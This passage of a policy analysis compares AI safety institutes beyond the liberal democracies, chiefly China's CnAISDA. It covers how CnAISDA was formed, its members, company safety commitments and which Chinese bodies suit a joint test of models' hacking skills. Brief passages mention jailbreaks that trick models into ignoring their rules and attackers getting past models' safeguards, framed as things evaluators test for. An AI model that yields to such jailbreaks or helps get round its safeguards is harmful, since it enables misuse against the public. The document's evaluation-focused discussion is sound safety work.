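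Timing may partly explain India's absence from the Network, which first met two months before India announced its institute. But other countries joined without an institute, so the founders seem to have chosen members on diplomatic grounds, case by case, without a consistent test. India still has some contact with the group. The UK AI Security Institute announced that members would meet at the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026, to compare lessons and agree on priorities.

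The Indian government planned its institute on a hub-and-spoke model, in which it coordinates universities and research organisations working on particular problems. Much of the research it had already commissioned under the same national programme concerned bias, privacy, explaining how models reach their decisions, and tools for auditing algorithms. That research is useful, but it is quite different from testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack. An announcement and research grants do not show that the institute can test a frontier model. A prospective partner should ask for a finished evaluation, with its method, and try to repeat part of it.

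The structure of India's institute also affects whom to contact. A university team may be the right counterpart for a study of bias in Hindi or Tamil, while an agreement to exchange unpublished results would need to involve the ministry. Singapore divides its institute in a similar way, but between only two bodies.

### The Gulf states and Russia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Russia are harder cases because all three indices class them as autocracies. Freedom House gives them 18, 9 and 12 points respectively. Nord and colleagues class the two Gulf monarchies as closed autocracies and Russia as an electoral autocracy. Each country has organisations that work on AI safety in some sense, but they are not equivalent to Britain's or Singapore's institutes.

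The UAE has the most advanced developers of the three. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, builds the Falcon models. G42 is a large AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is the national security adviser and the president's brother. Both organisations signed the voluntary safety commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and G42 later published a framework for managing severe risks. These are promises by developers about their own models, not tests by a separate public body. Such a body would struggle to be independent of G42 while the national security adviser chairs the company.

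Saudi Arabia has a similar problem within a single agency. The Saudi Data and AI Authority promotes the country's AI industry, has issued principles of AI ethics, and developed ALLaM, an Arabic language model. Its ethics principles do not show that it tests models, and if it tested ALLaM, it would not meet the requirement of independence from developers, however good its engineers were.

In Russia, the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences has had a research centre for trusted AI since 2021. The centre is closer to a technical counterpart than the Saudi authority is, but it mostly studies software flaws and attacks on machine-learning systems. Like *anquan*, the Russian word *bezopasnost* can mean either safety or security, so translated titles need the same care. Sanctions and the war in Ukraine would in any case make official cooperation with most Network members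 very difficult.

Until one of these institutes publishes a repeatable evaluation of a named model, its title and founding announcement are weak evidence of what it can do.

### How far Singapore's example applies to China

Singapore's institute shows that a country can have a working AI safety institute without being a liberal democracy. Although one party dominates the country's politics, the institute runs tests that other governments use, publishes its methods and has led colleagues from eight other network members through two complicated exercises.

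Singapore differs from China in two ways that matter for its institute's freedom to report bad news. First, although one party dominates, opposition parties contest elections and won ten of the 97 elected seats in parliament in 2025, so at least some politicians could ask in public why a report had disappeared. Second, Singapore has no frontier developer, so when the institute finds a weakness in a leading model, a foreign company has to deal with it. Singapore's best-known models, the government-funded SEA-LION family, serve Southeast Asian languages and do not compete with those of OpenAI or DeepSeek.

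None of the other countries combines a party-state with leading AI developers either. The UAE and Russia have their own developers, but their models trail the frontier, and neither country is a party-state like China. India has competitive elections, and its growing AI industry is also behind the leaders. A Chinese institute would have to report on companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which the ruling party wants to succeed for economic and strategic reasons. No institute in this group has had to do anything comparable.

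## How China built its counterpart

In the summer of 2024 China had no national AI safety institute, but several groups of researchers wanted to become one. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic AI risks since the late 2010s. A vice minister of science and technology had led China's delegation to the Bletchley summit. China also attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the Seoul Statement.

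The fullest account of what followed is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. These methods are better suited to finding out who organised CnAISDA and when than why party leaders agreed to it. The paper says only that their support "likely" came mainly from a wish to take part in international talks. Much of the other English-language evidence comes from the same people. Two of them wrote an earlier article on the subject, and all three wrote about it again in October 2025, so agreement between these accounts is not independent confirmation.

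### Rival bids in 2024

The idea of a Chinese institute became public in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists supported it at a conference in Beijing. In July, Andrew Yao, China's most respected computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, called for an institute that could join the growing international group. The Party leadership then adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". Its decision did not mention an institute or specify which risks it meant, but it listed the goal alongside pandemics and cybersecurity. Some observers took this as a sign that the leadership might back an institute.

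A Shanghai group launched in July, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance followed in September. In *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, Elmgren and Guest described both as competing for promotion to the national level. The Beijing institute shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted a meeting with the British institute in October. The Beijing institute's head, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September, he showed a slide at the United Nations that presented another network as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute.

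Websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute also appeared. One used the Chinese name that CnAISDA later adopted but listed no people or organisations, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). A foreign institute looking for a counterpart that autumn could easily have mistaken a local project for the national one.

### The condition for an invitation

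The foreign pressure came from the Network's first meeting, which the Biden administration was preparing for November 2024. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that China did not want to be left out. "International AI policy interlocutors" told the Chinese side that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts concerned about AI safety then began pressing their government to create one.

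Sheehan does not name these interlocutors, so it is unclear whether they spoke for the American hosts or were guessing what the hosts wanted. Kenya and Australia received invitations without having an institute, so the condition did not apply to everyone. Meeting it would not have guaranteed China a seat. Elmgren and Guest thought this might explain some of Beijing's hesitation, because it would have been embarrassing to copy a Western model to join a Western-led group and then be turned away.

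China did not attend the November meeting as a member, although individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. DigiChina concluded that this was at least partly because China lacked an institute. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended the Paris AI summit in February 2025, reports a view from the Chinese delegation that Washington was using the group of institutes to settle Western standards for testing AI without China. Both explanations may be right, because a formal requirement to have an institute could also be a polite way to keep a country out.

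### An association instead of an agency

Inside China, parts of the bureaucracy competed through the late summer and autumn of 2024 over who would own the new body. Sheehan heard this from others and does not say which agencies took part. The likeliest contestants are the four with the largest roles in AI policy:

- the CAC, which writes and enforces the binding rules;
- the Ministry of Science and Technology, which had represented China at Bletchley;
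- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), whose subordinate bodies write industry standards and test products;
- the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, which the leadership apparently asked to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT appeared.

The government eventually chose an association of existing institutions. According to Singer and colleagues, this meant it did not have to choose among them and could decide later who should regulate advanced AI. Geopolitechs suspected that the research institutions had no common leader and that the government had not made up its mind. Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing organisations.

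CnAISDA first appeared in early February 2025 as an English-only website with many dead links. It launched on 11 February at the Paris summit, where it was described in the official list of side events as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". Its founding document proposed putting the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance, with AI safety institutes sharing good practice and discussing common risks.

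The English version of that document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls for warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds. The association's name also puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. A foreign partner should therefore have someone who reads both languages compare the two versions of any joint text.

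The association's relationship to the government is still uncertain. Sheehan and others "were told" that it comes under the NDRC, although it is not formally a government body. The best public evidence is a July 2025 speech by Huo Fupeng, who directs an NDRC centre for innovation. He said that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes this as the first public confirmation by an official. Huo's appearance fits Sheehan's account, but he did not say that the association reports to the NDRC.

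### Members and leading figures

Eight institutions founded the association.

| Institution | What it is |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | A leading university in Beijing, which provides the association's address, telephone number and many of its experts |
| Peking University | A university with a well-known group working on keeping AI systems under human control |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | A government-backed research centre, on a US trade blacklist since March 2025 |
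| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A state-backed laboratory that builds and tests AI models |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | A research institute that co-hosted the Paris launch |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | A state research institute where Zeng Yi is a professor |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | A think tank under MIIT that tests AI systems, helps write standards and advises on policy |
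| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | A research and support body under MIIT, concerned with industrial development |

Unlike the other members, CCID had played little part in international discussions of AI. Singer and colleagues guess that it may provide administrative support, as it does for the semiconductor industry's association, or may be there to represent the development side. CCID also offers testing and other services to the military industry, which some foreign partners will want to know before they deal with the association as a whole.

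The list leaves out both city institutes that had competed for the national role, although Zeng himself takes part through the Institute of Automation. It also leaves out the standards committee TC260 and the CAC, the agency with the clearest power to keep a model off the Chinese market.

The association named no director at its launch, and its website listed ten experts but not their roles. Yao gives it scientific standing as China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He helps convene a series of dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists on extreme risks, and told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "we are going to be eliminated" if people did nothing about AI.

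Xue Lan is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the advisory committee that published ethical norms in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, became the association's main public advocate, though its website did not list her. In a newspaper article about the launch, she defended open-source AI against the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had warned that openly releasing powerful models could be catastrophic. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people find problems. Her argument also suited Chinese industry, since many of the country's leading developers release their models openly.

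These people are well connected and had voiced concern about AI before the association existed. But Sheehan warns that the Chinese experts best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power, and that those with power often have little experience with foreigners or interest in them.

### What the association does

CnAISDA mainly represents China in discussions abroad. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. The British institute had more than 100 employees at the time. Their later article in AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, reported no change by October. The association does not test models, although some of its members do.

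Its public record consists mostly of meetings and statements. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it organised a three-hour session, the first of the conference's main sessions to deal explicitly with safety. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI considered the warning significant because CAICT advises on policy and helps write standards.

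A year later the association held a closed workshop at the same conference on testing frontier models and recognising each other's safety standards. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University (2026), in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"*, reports that more than 70 people came. They included members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, four countries that belong to the Network. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated evaluation, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a scale for rating how mature an organisation's safety work is. All the work presented came from the association's member institutions. The association itself convened the meeting, and the foreign participants at least knew whom to contact afterwards.

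### The companies' commitments

The association's name also appears on a set of commitments by Chinese companies. The China AI Industry Alliance, which is guided by MIIT, published the first version in December 2024. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) had 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the text closely resembled the commitments AI companies had made at the Seoul summit. Both included testing for severe threats and openness about what models can and cannot do.

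CAICT reissued the commitments under CnAISDA's name on 26 July 2025. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, republished CAICT's announcement with the full text in both languages. Companies commit to appoint someone responsible for safety, test models before releasing or updating them, protect their data and infrastructure, and disclose their models' limitations. The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth, on frontier research, now covers misuse in high-risk situations but no longer mentions AI agents or robots. The new version also adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation.

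The Chinese promises are weaker than the Seoul commitments on how companies must respond to risk. In Seoul, companies agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would trigger specific safety measures. The Chinese text calls for companies to define "realistic" baselines for risk but does not specify what they must do if a model exceeds one. It also gives no outside body the right to test a model, so neither CAICT nor the association gained access to unreleased systems through it.

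Accounts differ on who signed the second version. AI Frontiers says that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. Concordia AI reports that a new official website showed five more companies, including the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and the phone maker Honor, joining the original 17, which would still include DeepSeek. CAICT's announcement names no companies. The website may have carried over the December signatures even though DeepSeek never endorsed the new text. Until DeepSeek or CAICT clarifies this, a foreign institute shouldn't assume that DeepSeek has accepted the 2025 version.

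Little is known about whether the companies keep their promises. The official website summarised 43 common practices, but Concordia AI found them too generic to show what any particular company did. Three Chinese developers (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had signed the Seoul commitments, and AI Frontiers judged in October 2025 that none had fulfilled them, although it called compliance patchy worldwide. Visitors to Shanghai in July 2026 still heard that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of following government rules. Any voluntary promise beyond those rules therefore needs separate evidence that the company acts on it.

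### A list of names or a distributed system?

Soon after the launch, Geopolitechs argued that the association was "not even a concrete organization" and that its importance would be doubtful if it only listed institutions under a common name, without authority or resources. In 2026, Sheehan was still unsure whether the association had any power beyond that of its members.

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society, thinks this criticism compares China with the wrong model. In his section of *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he writes that foreigners who kept asking where China's institute was may have been asking the wrong question. Beijing often governs important technologies, such as semiconductors and biotechnology, through overlapping institutions instead of one independent agency, and he sees the same pattern in AI safety. The Shanghai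 AI Laboratory builds testing tools, Tsinghua and Zeng's institute in Beijing work out which risks to test for, and CAICT and TC260 write standards. Triolo saw these groups appear together throughout the July 2026 conference and concludes that they are becoming a serious counterpart for foreign institutes.

The lack of a single institute doesn't mean that China lacks expertise. Judging China only by CnAISDA's missing staff would overlook most of the people in the country who can test a model. Some members of the Network would also fail that standard. Singapore, for example, divides its institute between a university and a government agency.

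Triolo's evidence for a working system is thinner. Organisations that share a stage at a conference may cooperate very little the rest of the year, and the organisers choose what visitors see. His colleague Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference, was less impressed. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that in practice "safety" still meant security and control of information, and he found that the companies gave little attention to loss of control. Triolo accepts that China has not yet combined its strengths into a trusted national capacity for independent evaluation.

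For the system to work as an institute does, someone in it has to obtain the models and someone has to act on the results. The CAC can require tests before a launch. It has used them mainly for content security, but in the past two years it has begun to cover other risks. CAICT has the technical staff, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invites companies to register for its assessments, which suggests that they can decline. No published rule obliges the CAC to act when CAICT or a laboratory finds a dangerous ability. China may therefore have a gap between expertise and authority like the one Asia Society described in Washington.

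### The Shanghai AI Laboratory as developer and tester

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the best test of Triolo's argument because he considers it perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China. Its OpenCompass platform runs hundreds of benchmarks on open and proprietary models. In July 2025 the laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks, written with Concordia AI, and an assessment of 18 Chinese and foreign models. The testers used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the risks and methods had moved closer to those of American and British evaluators. Concordia AI's favourable account of this work carries less weight because Concordia helped produce the work.

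The laboratory also develops AI models, including the InternLM language models. Triolo regards this work as a source of its skill. People who train large models learn how safety training changes a model's behaviour and how test questions can leak into its training data. They also work with internal data and intermediate versions that outside testers rarely see.

The same experience creates a conflict of interest. Triolo lists the laboratory's roles as developer, government-supported research institution, commercial operation and potential evaluator of competing models. If it reported that an Alibaba model was dangerous, Alibaba could object that the evaluator was a competitor. A favourable report on the laboratory's own model, InternLM, would be just as hard to trust. The British institute also depends on companies' goodwill, but it does not sell a rival product, so a company risks less by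 showing it an unreleased model.

Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to unreleased models from companies such as DeepSeek, Tencent or Zhipu, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The laboratory can still test many leading Chinese models without permission because they are released openly, but by then everyone else can download them too, and the developer cannot take them back. A warning before release would be more useful, but the laboratory has no known right to the access it would need to give one.

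The laboratory meets only some of the conditions for a working institute. It has the technical skill and has published assessments of named models, some of them Chinese, but it lacks independence from developers, assured access to models before release and a known way for its findings to lead to a decision. A network could in principle supply what one member lacks, for instance if the CAC sent unreleased models to the laboratory and acted on its reports. There is no publicly documented case in which a Chinese tester found a dangerous ability before launch and the developer or regulator changed the release because of it. One such case would be the most persuasive evidence for Triolo's view.

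### Changes since August 2026

Chinese officials have talked more about severe AI risks since the conference, but they have not announced a new national institute. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* up to 29 October report that the CAC drew attention to loss of control and biological risks, TC260 published a third version of its safety framework, and the technology company ByteDance set up a safety department.

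In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, whose ministry runs China's foreign intelligence service, urged China to quickly build a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His appeal suggests that at least one powerful part of the government considers the existing arrangements incomplete, 19 months after the launch in Paris. It does not show that Beijing wants an independent tester. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely confident that they can govern the technology. A system led by the security services might also share even less with foreigners than the present one does.

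## Choosing a Chinese counterpart for a given task

China's testers, standards writers and regulators work in different organisations, so a foreign institute has to know what it wants from an exchange before deciding whom to approach. Two guides cover most of the candidates. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published *Chinese AISI Counterparts* in October 2024, four months before CnAISDA appeared. Sheehan mapped the Chinese bureaucracy in 2026, after Washington and Beijing agreed to start government talks on AI. The two guides agree on most of the facts, but their advice about the CAC is almost opposite.

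### The IAPS search

IAPS looked for Chinese institutions doing work like that of the British and American institutes. It first reviewed English-language writing on Chinese AI governance, including Concordia AI's publications, a series by Sheehan and a book chapter by the legal scholar Angela Zhang. It then searched in Chinese on Google and Sogou, using two possible translations of "AI safety institute" and combining "AI *anquan*" with words for testing, standards and international cooperation. Finally, it searched for the same terms on Chinese government websites.

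IAPS required an institution to pass two tests. It had to perform at least one of an AI safety institute's functions (research, standards or cooperation). If this was not most of its work, IAPS wanted more than one sign of it, such as several publications. The institution also had to belong to the government or have close links to it, because such bodies probably have more influence on policy and resemble the institutes that might contact them. This ruled out most university and company laboratories. IAPS also left out bodies that only fund research, such as the National Natural Science Foundation of China.

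IAPS profiled nine established bodies, counting CAICT and its affiliates as one, and recommended five of them.

| Body | Recommended for | Main evidence in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Evaluations | Had tested more than 60 models from over 30 organisations by March 2024 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Research, evaluations and international cooperation | A widely used evaluation platform and several safety benchmarks |
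| TC260 | Standards | A framework for managing AI risks and guidance on testing generative AI |
| Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University | International cooperation | A yearly international forum and unofficial dialogues with foreign experts |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | International cooperation | Conferences and dialogues on extreme risks |

Some of these bodies do more than IAPS recommended them for. BAAI, for example, develops large models and runs an evaluation platform, FlagEval, but many of FlagEval's "safety" categories are about protecting China's political system and national image. IAPS thought BAAI was most useful for bringing people together. BAAI's 2023 and 2024 conferences included safety forums with foreign researchers, and it helped host one of the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists on extreme risks. The American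 trade restrictions imposed in 2025 have made BAAI a more awkward partner.

CAICT's strength is its reach across Chinese industry, since it leads the China AI Industry Alliance and has long tested companies' products. Several experts told IAPS that companies take part in the tests largely for commercial reasons, because they can show customers a good score. A company that expects a bad score has little reason to register. When CAICT published the scores from the first round of its safety benchmark, in early 2024, it didn't say which of the eight models received each score. A foreign institute could learn from the method but couldn't use those results to judge a particular model.

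The Tsinghua institute does policy research and does not test models. It is useful for learning how influential Chinese experts think and for reaching people with government connections. A closely linked Tsinghua centre runs a dialogue on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution in Washington. Participants have worked on a shared glossary and discussed AI in the control of nuclear weapons. IAPS advised dealing with the individuals at TC260 who had worked on AI safety standards, because the committee covers a wide range of technology.

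The recommendations have held up fairly well. Four of the five bodies, all except TC260, became part of CnAISDA the following February, so IAPS had largely identified the institutions that China would present to foreigners. However, the method finds organisations that publish and attend conferences, and would mostly miss a body that tests models in secret. The study has no profile of the Ministry of State Security, although the ministry tests for cyber vulnerabilities. IAPS also warned that its recommendations were not a blanket approval of cooperation.

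### Peng Cheng Laboratory

Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen shows how a technically strong candidate can be a poor choice. It supplied the computing power for two of China's most advanced models in 2021. Its director, Gao Wen, has written in detail about humans losing control of AI, and in 2018 he gave a presentation on AI to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group. Other researchers there have worked on watermarking and on aligning models with people's preferences.

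IAPS nevertheless considered the laboratory less suitable for international work because of its close links to the Chinese military. It formally collaborates with the military's National University of Defense Technology and is one of China's main cyber ranges, simulated networks on which people practise attack and defence. These facilities might make it good at testing a model's hacking skills, but IAPS thought some of the laboratory's work was probably for offensive operations, so a better test could also help attackers.

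Some recommended bodies also have military connections. Almost all the guiding experts of an ethics working group in CAICT's industry alliance came from seven universities with especially close military ties. IAPS mentions this in a footnote and still recommends CAICT. It evidently saw a difference between a laboratory that trains hackers alongside the military and an alliance that takes ethics advice from professors at military-linked universities. That seems reasonable, but it means a partner has to examine what a connection involves before rejecting a body because of it.

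### The dispute over the CAC

IAPS called the CAC "an undesirable counterpart" mainly because of its central role in censorship. Democratic institutions may not want to deal with a censor, and any technology or information they shared with it would be especially likely to contribute to human rights abuses. The CAC is also a regulator, so it differs in structure from the British and American institutes. But IAPS recognised that the CAC is important because it would probably make the decision if China ever blocked a model that could copy itself or help make biological weapons.

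Sheehan gives this power more weight. He considers the CAC and its subordinate organisations the best counterpart for talks on mandatory testing, evaluation and standards for frontier models. He also points to its political access. Xi Jinping used to chair the Party commission that the CAC serves, and Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now. A warning that reached the CAC would therefore have to pass through few intermediaries to reach China's top leaders.

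Two bodies under the CAC do much of the technical work. They are TC260 and CNCERT, which coordinates the response to cybersecurity incidents. In 2025 they published a second version of the AI safety framework, with much more on extreme risks. TC260 has also set up a working group on AI *anquan*, WG9, and is using the framework's list of risks to plan new technical standards. Sheehan expects WG9 to become a key part of how China deals with frontier risks. These changes came after the IAPS study, which may explain some of the difference between the two guides.

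Sheehan also sees practical drawbacks to the CAC, a Party-centred organisation concerned mostly with ideology and domestic affairs. It dealt with American technology companies in the early 2010s and still hosts an international internet conference, but as far as he knows it has little experience discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials. He therefore suggests it could lead a working group on testing but is unlikely to lead a whole delegation.

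The two guides probably disagree because they were advising different readers. Better information on one side is an unlikely explanation, since IAPS used Sheehan's earlier work as a source and he gave feedback on its study. IAPS had in mind technical institutes that might hand over test data or tools, which a censor could misuse. Sheehan was writing about government talks, where delegations mostly exchange views, and one that met nobody with power over releases would have wasted an opportunity. Someone could follow both recommendations by discussing release decisions with the CAC while giving it nothing that would help with surveillance or censorship.

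In practice, their advice differs less than it seems to, because IAPS recommends TC260, which Sheehan lists among the organisations under the CAC. The Shanghai AI Laboratory also leads a working group on safety evaluation within an industry association that the CAC manages, and BAAI, Tsinghua University and CNCERT belong to the group. An institute that refused all contact with the CAC's network would have to avoid TC260, the Shanghai laboratory and BAAI, or at least some of their staff, and perhaps the Tsinghua institute as well. Avoiding only the CAC's own officials would be easier and would still prevent contact with the office that handles censorship.

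For other subjects, Sheehan suggests other counterparts:

- the NDRC for AI policy as a whole, including economic development;
- the Ministry of Science and Technology for the scientific direction of AI and its long-term effects;
- MIIT for practical applications and industry standards;
- the foreign ministry and the Party's foreign affairs commission for international governance.

He adds that a foreign government cannot simply pick from such a list. China decides whom to send and will have its own views on whom to meet.

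### The expertise-authority gap

An ideal counterpart could understand a test result and act on it. Asia Society argues that neither China nor the United States has such a body. Its July 2026 analysis lists five things a government needs for serious talks on frontier AI: technical evaluation, national-security review, an understanding of the effects on industry, diplomatic coordination, and access to political leaders. Both governments have agencies that can provide each of these, but neither has a single agency that combines them.

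In Washington, CAISI lacks power over releases, and the other candidates have limits too. The NSA has far more influence in government than CAISI, and the national cyber director's office has been trying to take the lead, but neither was built to evaluate the full range of model behaviour. The Treasury leads the talks with China because the president chose its secretary, Scott Bessent, to do so. Bessent is close to the president, but he has a small staff, and his department is not usually a major player in AI policy.

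China has a similar problem. The CAC decides which AI services may launch, but its main concern has been content. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, enforces network security, and the NDRC coordinates plans and investment. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but cannot direct any of these agencies. Asia Society found no sign that the technical laboratories work with cybersecurity and biosecurity experts as CAISI does, or that they have an arrangement with the police to test models under classified conditions. CnAISDA seems to be on good terms with Chinese developers, but its members' testers do not appear to work as closely with those developers as CAISI's testers do with American companies.

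This makes it easy for the two sides to misunderstand each other. Chinese researchers have argued that they need access to a system to assess its safety. Testers normally ask for this, including the British institute, but in Washington the request can sound like an attempt to obtain American technology. Diplomats may not know which parts of the request are technically necessary, and testers may not have permission to offer a compromise.

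Asia Society accepts that distrust and competition are more fundamental obstacles than bureaucracy, but argues that fragmented institutions help explain why talks can fail even when leaders want them to succeed. Its main example is the 2024 Geneva dialogue, which it says did not survive the change of American president because generalists from the National Security Council and the State Department had run it. That is plausible, but the new administration might have dropped the Biden team's channel even if CAISI's predecessor had run it.

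The gap also matters more for some tasks than for others. To agree on a joint rule that certain test results should stop a release, both delegations need someone who can commit their government. Two laboratories don't need any power over companies to find out why they get different scores for the same model. Sheehan expects the most important safety measures to be domestic, with the two countries learning from each other's testing practices and coordinating lightly. On that view, a counterpart with skill but no authority can still be very useful.

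### An example: testing models for hacking skills

The table compares five possible Chinese counterparts for a member of the Network that wants to exchange methods for testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The ratings are rough judgements, and the public evidence on the Ministry of State Security is especially limited.

| Body | Skill | Authority | Openness to foreigners | Legal and security obstacles |
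|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Much testing experience, but little of it on hacking | Advises MIIT; no known power to stop a release | Fairly open | Moderate; part of a ministry that collects reports of software flaws |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Best public record of the five | No known power to stop a release | Open | Moderate; export rules and staff links to a sanctioned company |
| TC260 | Writes test requirements, with no known testing of its own | Sets the technical standards that the CAC's rules rely on | Limited; best through individual experts | Low if the exchange covers only published standards |
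| CAC | Relies heavily on CNCERT and TC260 | Can keep a model from launching | Little experience with foreign officials | High, because of its role in censorship |
| Ministry of State Security's testing bodies | Probably high on software flaws; unknown on AI models | Strong on state security; role in releases unclear | Almost closed | Very high; it is a foreign intelligence service |

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's early work shows why a partner should ask exactly what a test measures. Its SALAD-Bench, from June 2024, included requests for help with cyberattacks. An earlier paper checked whether models would write hacking tools based on known vulnerabilities. Both mainly test whether a model agrees to harmful requests. The British and American institutes also test whether the attack would work, because a model that refuses every request can still be capable of hacking once someone gets round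 its safeguards. The laboratory's 2025 assessment, which used British testing software, is a better basis for an exchange than its older benchmarks.

CAICT's published work is further from the task. None of the 12 question categories in the first round of its safety benchmark covered hacking. In August 2024 CAICT added techniques such as jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its rules, but these test how well a model resists attack, not how well it can attack others. CAICT also began evaluating agents in 2024, mostly on planning and tool use. Its engineers could probably adapt that work, since a hacking agent needs both skills, but a foreign partner should first ask to see a completed cyber test.

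TC260 would be more useful later, once the testers had agreed on a method and wanted Chinese companies to adopt it. The CAC would matter for discussing which test results should delay a launch. Inviting either to the first technical meeting might make the laboratory's staff more cautious, although the laboratory might need official approval to hold the meeting.

Sheehan mentions the Ministry of State Security only briefly, as a foreign intelligence service involved in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. Outside researchers have long linked the ministry to the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which examines products for security flaws and runs a national database of them. The centre's staff may know more about hacking than anyone at CAICT. But the US government has accused hackers affiliated with the ministry of breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the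 world in 2021. A test that shows which model is best at finding new flaws could help such an organisation choose which model to use for hacking.

Chinese law limits the exchange whichever counterpart is chosen. Under rules in force since September 2021, companies must report flaws in their products to MIIT within two days, and nobody may share an undisclosed flaw with a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. If a model found a new flaw in widely used software during a joint test, the Chinese team might be unable to tell its partner. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, so the ministry could still see the material even if the counterpart is a civilian laboratory.

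American rules create obstacles in the other direction. Exporters can need a licence to send hacking software, or the technology behind it, to China. BAAI is on the trade blacklist, which adds requirements, although published research is generally exempt. The Shanghai AI Laboratory shares some staff with SenseTime, which is under US sanctions over surveillance in Xinjiang. In mid-2026, according to Asia Society, the US government also used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, fearing they would bypass its safeguards. Similar orders could come at short notice, so a joint test should use models whose weights are already public.

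On this evidence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory is the best starting point. The partners could run published tests on the same open model, in a practice environment containing only known flaws, and compare how they set up the model and scored its attempts. TC260's experts could join when the method was ready. CAICT would be a sensible second choice of partner, particularly if the aim were to spread a method among Chinese companies. The CAC belongs in separate talks between governments, and the Ministry of State Security should have no part in the technical exchange.

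Cybersecurity may not be the best subject for a first exchange, though. Asia Society lists it among the risks both governments already recognise, but calls it particularly sensitive because of reported Chinese operations against American infrastructure. The organisation suggests that the spread of nuclear and biological weapons might be easier to discuss, since neither government wants other states or groups to acquire them. The partners would still have to keep dangerous details out of the discussion.

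### Whom the two governments have chosen

The American and Chinese governments have so far chosen participants for their talks more by rank and diplomatic role than by skill in testing. No AI safety institute appears as a participant in any published account of those talks.

| Meeting | Chinese side | American side |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Foreign ministry (lead), science ministry, NDRC, CAC, MIIT, Party foreign affairs commission | National Security Council and State Department (leads), Commerce Department |
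| New York, 20 September 2026 | Vice Premier He Lifeng (lead) | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (lead), Trade Representative Jamieson Greer |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | President Xi Jinping | President Donald Trump, with Bessent also making the trip |

The list of Geneva participants comes from Sheehan, who is less certain that it is complete for the American side. China sent its main AI agencies, including the CAC, but put the foreign ministry's department for North America in charge. The US Commerce Department, which housed the US AI Safety Institute, took part, but neither Sheehan nor Asia Society says that anyone from the institute attended. CnAISDA did not exist yet. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the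 two countries.

The current talks came out of the summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had not published a statement when Asia Society wrote its analysis. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials favoured the talks because they thought Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States, so both sides have a reason to keep their best testers out of the talks or limit what they say.

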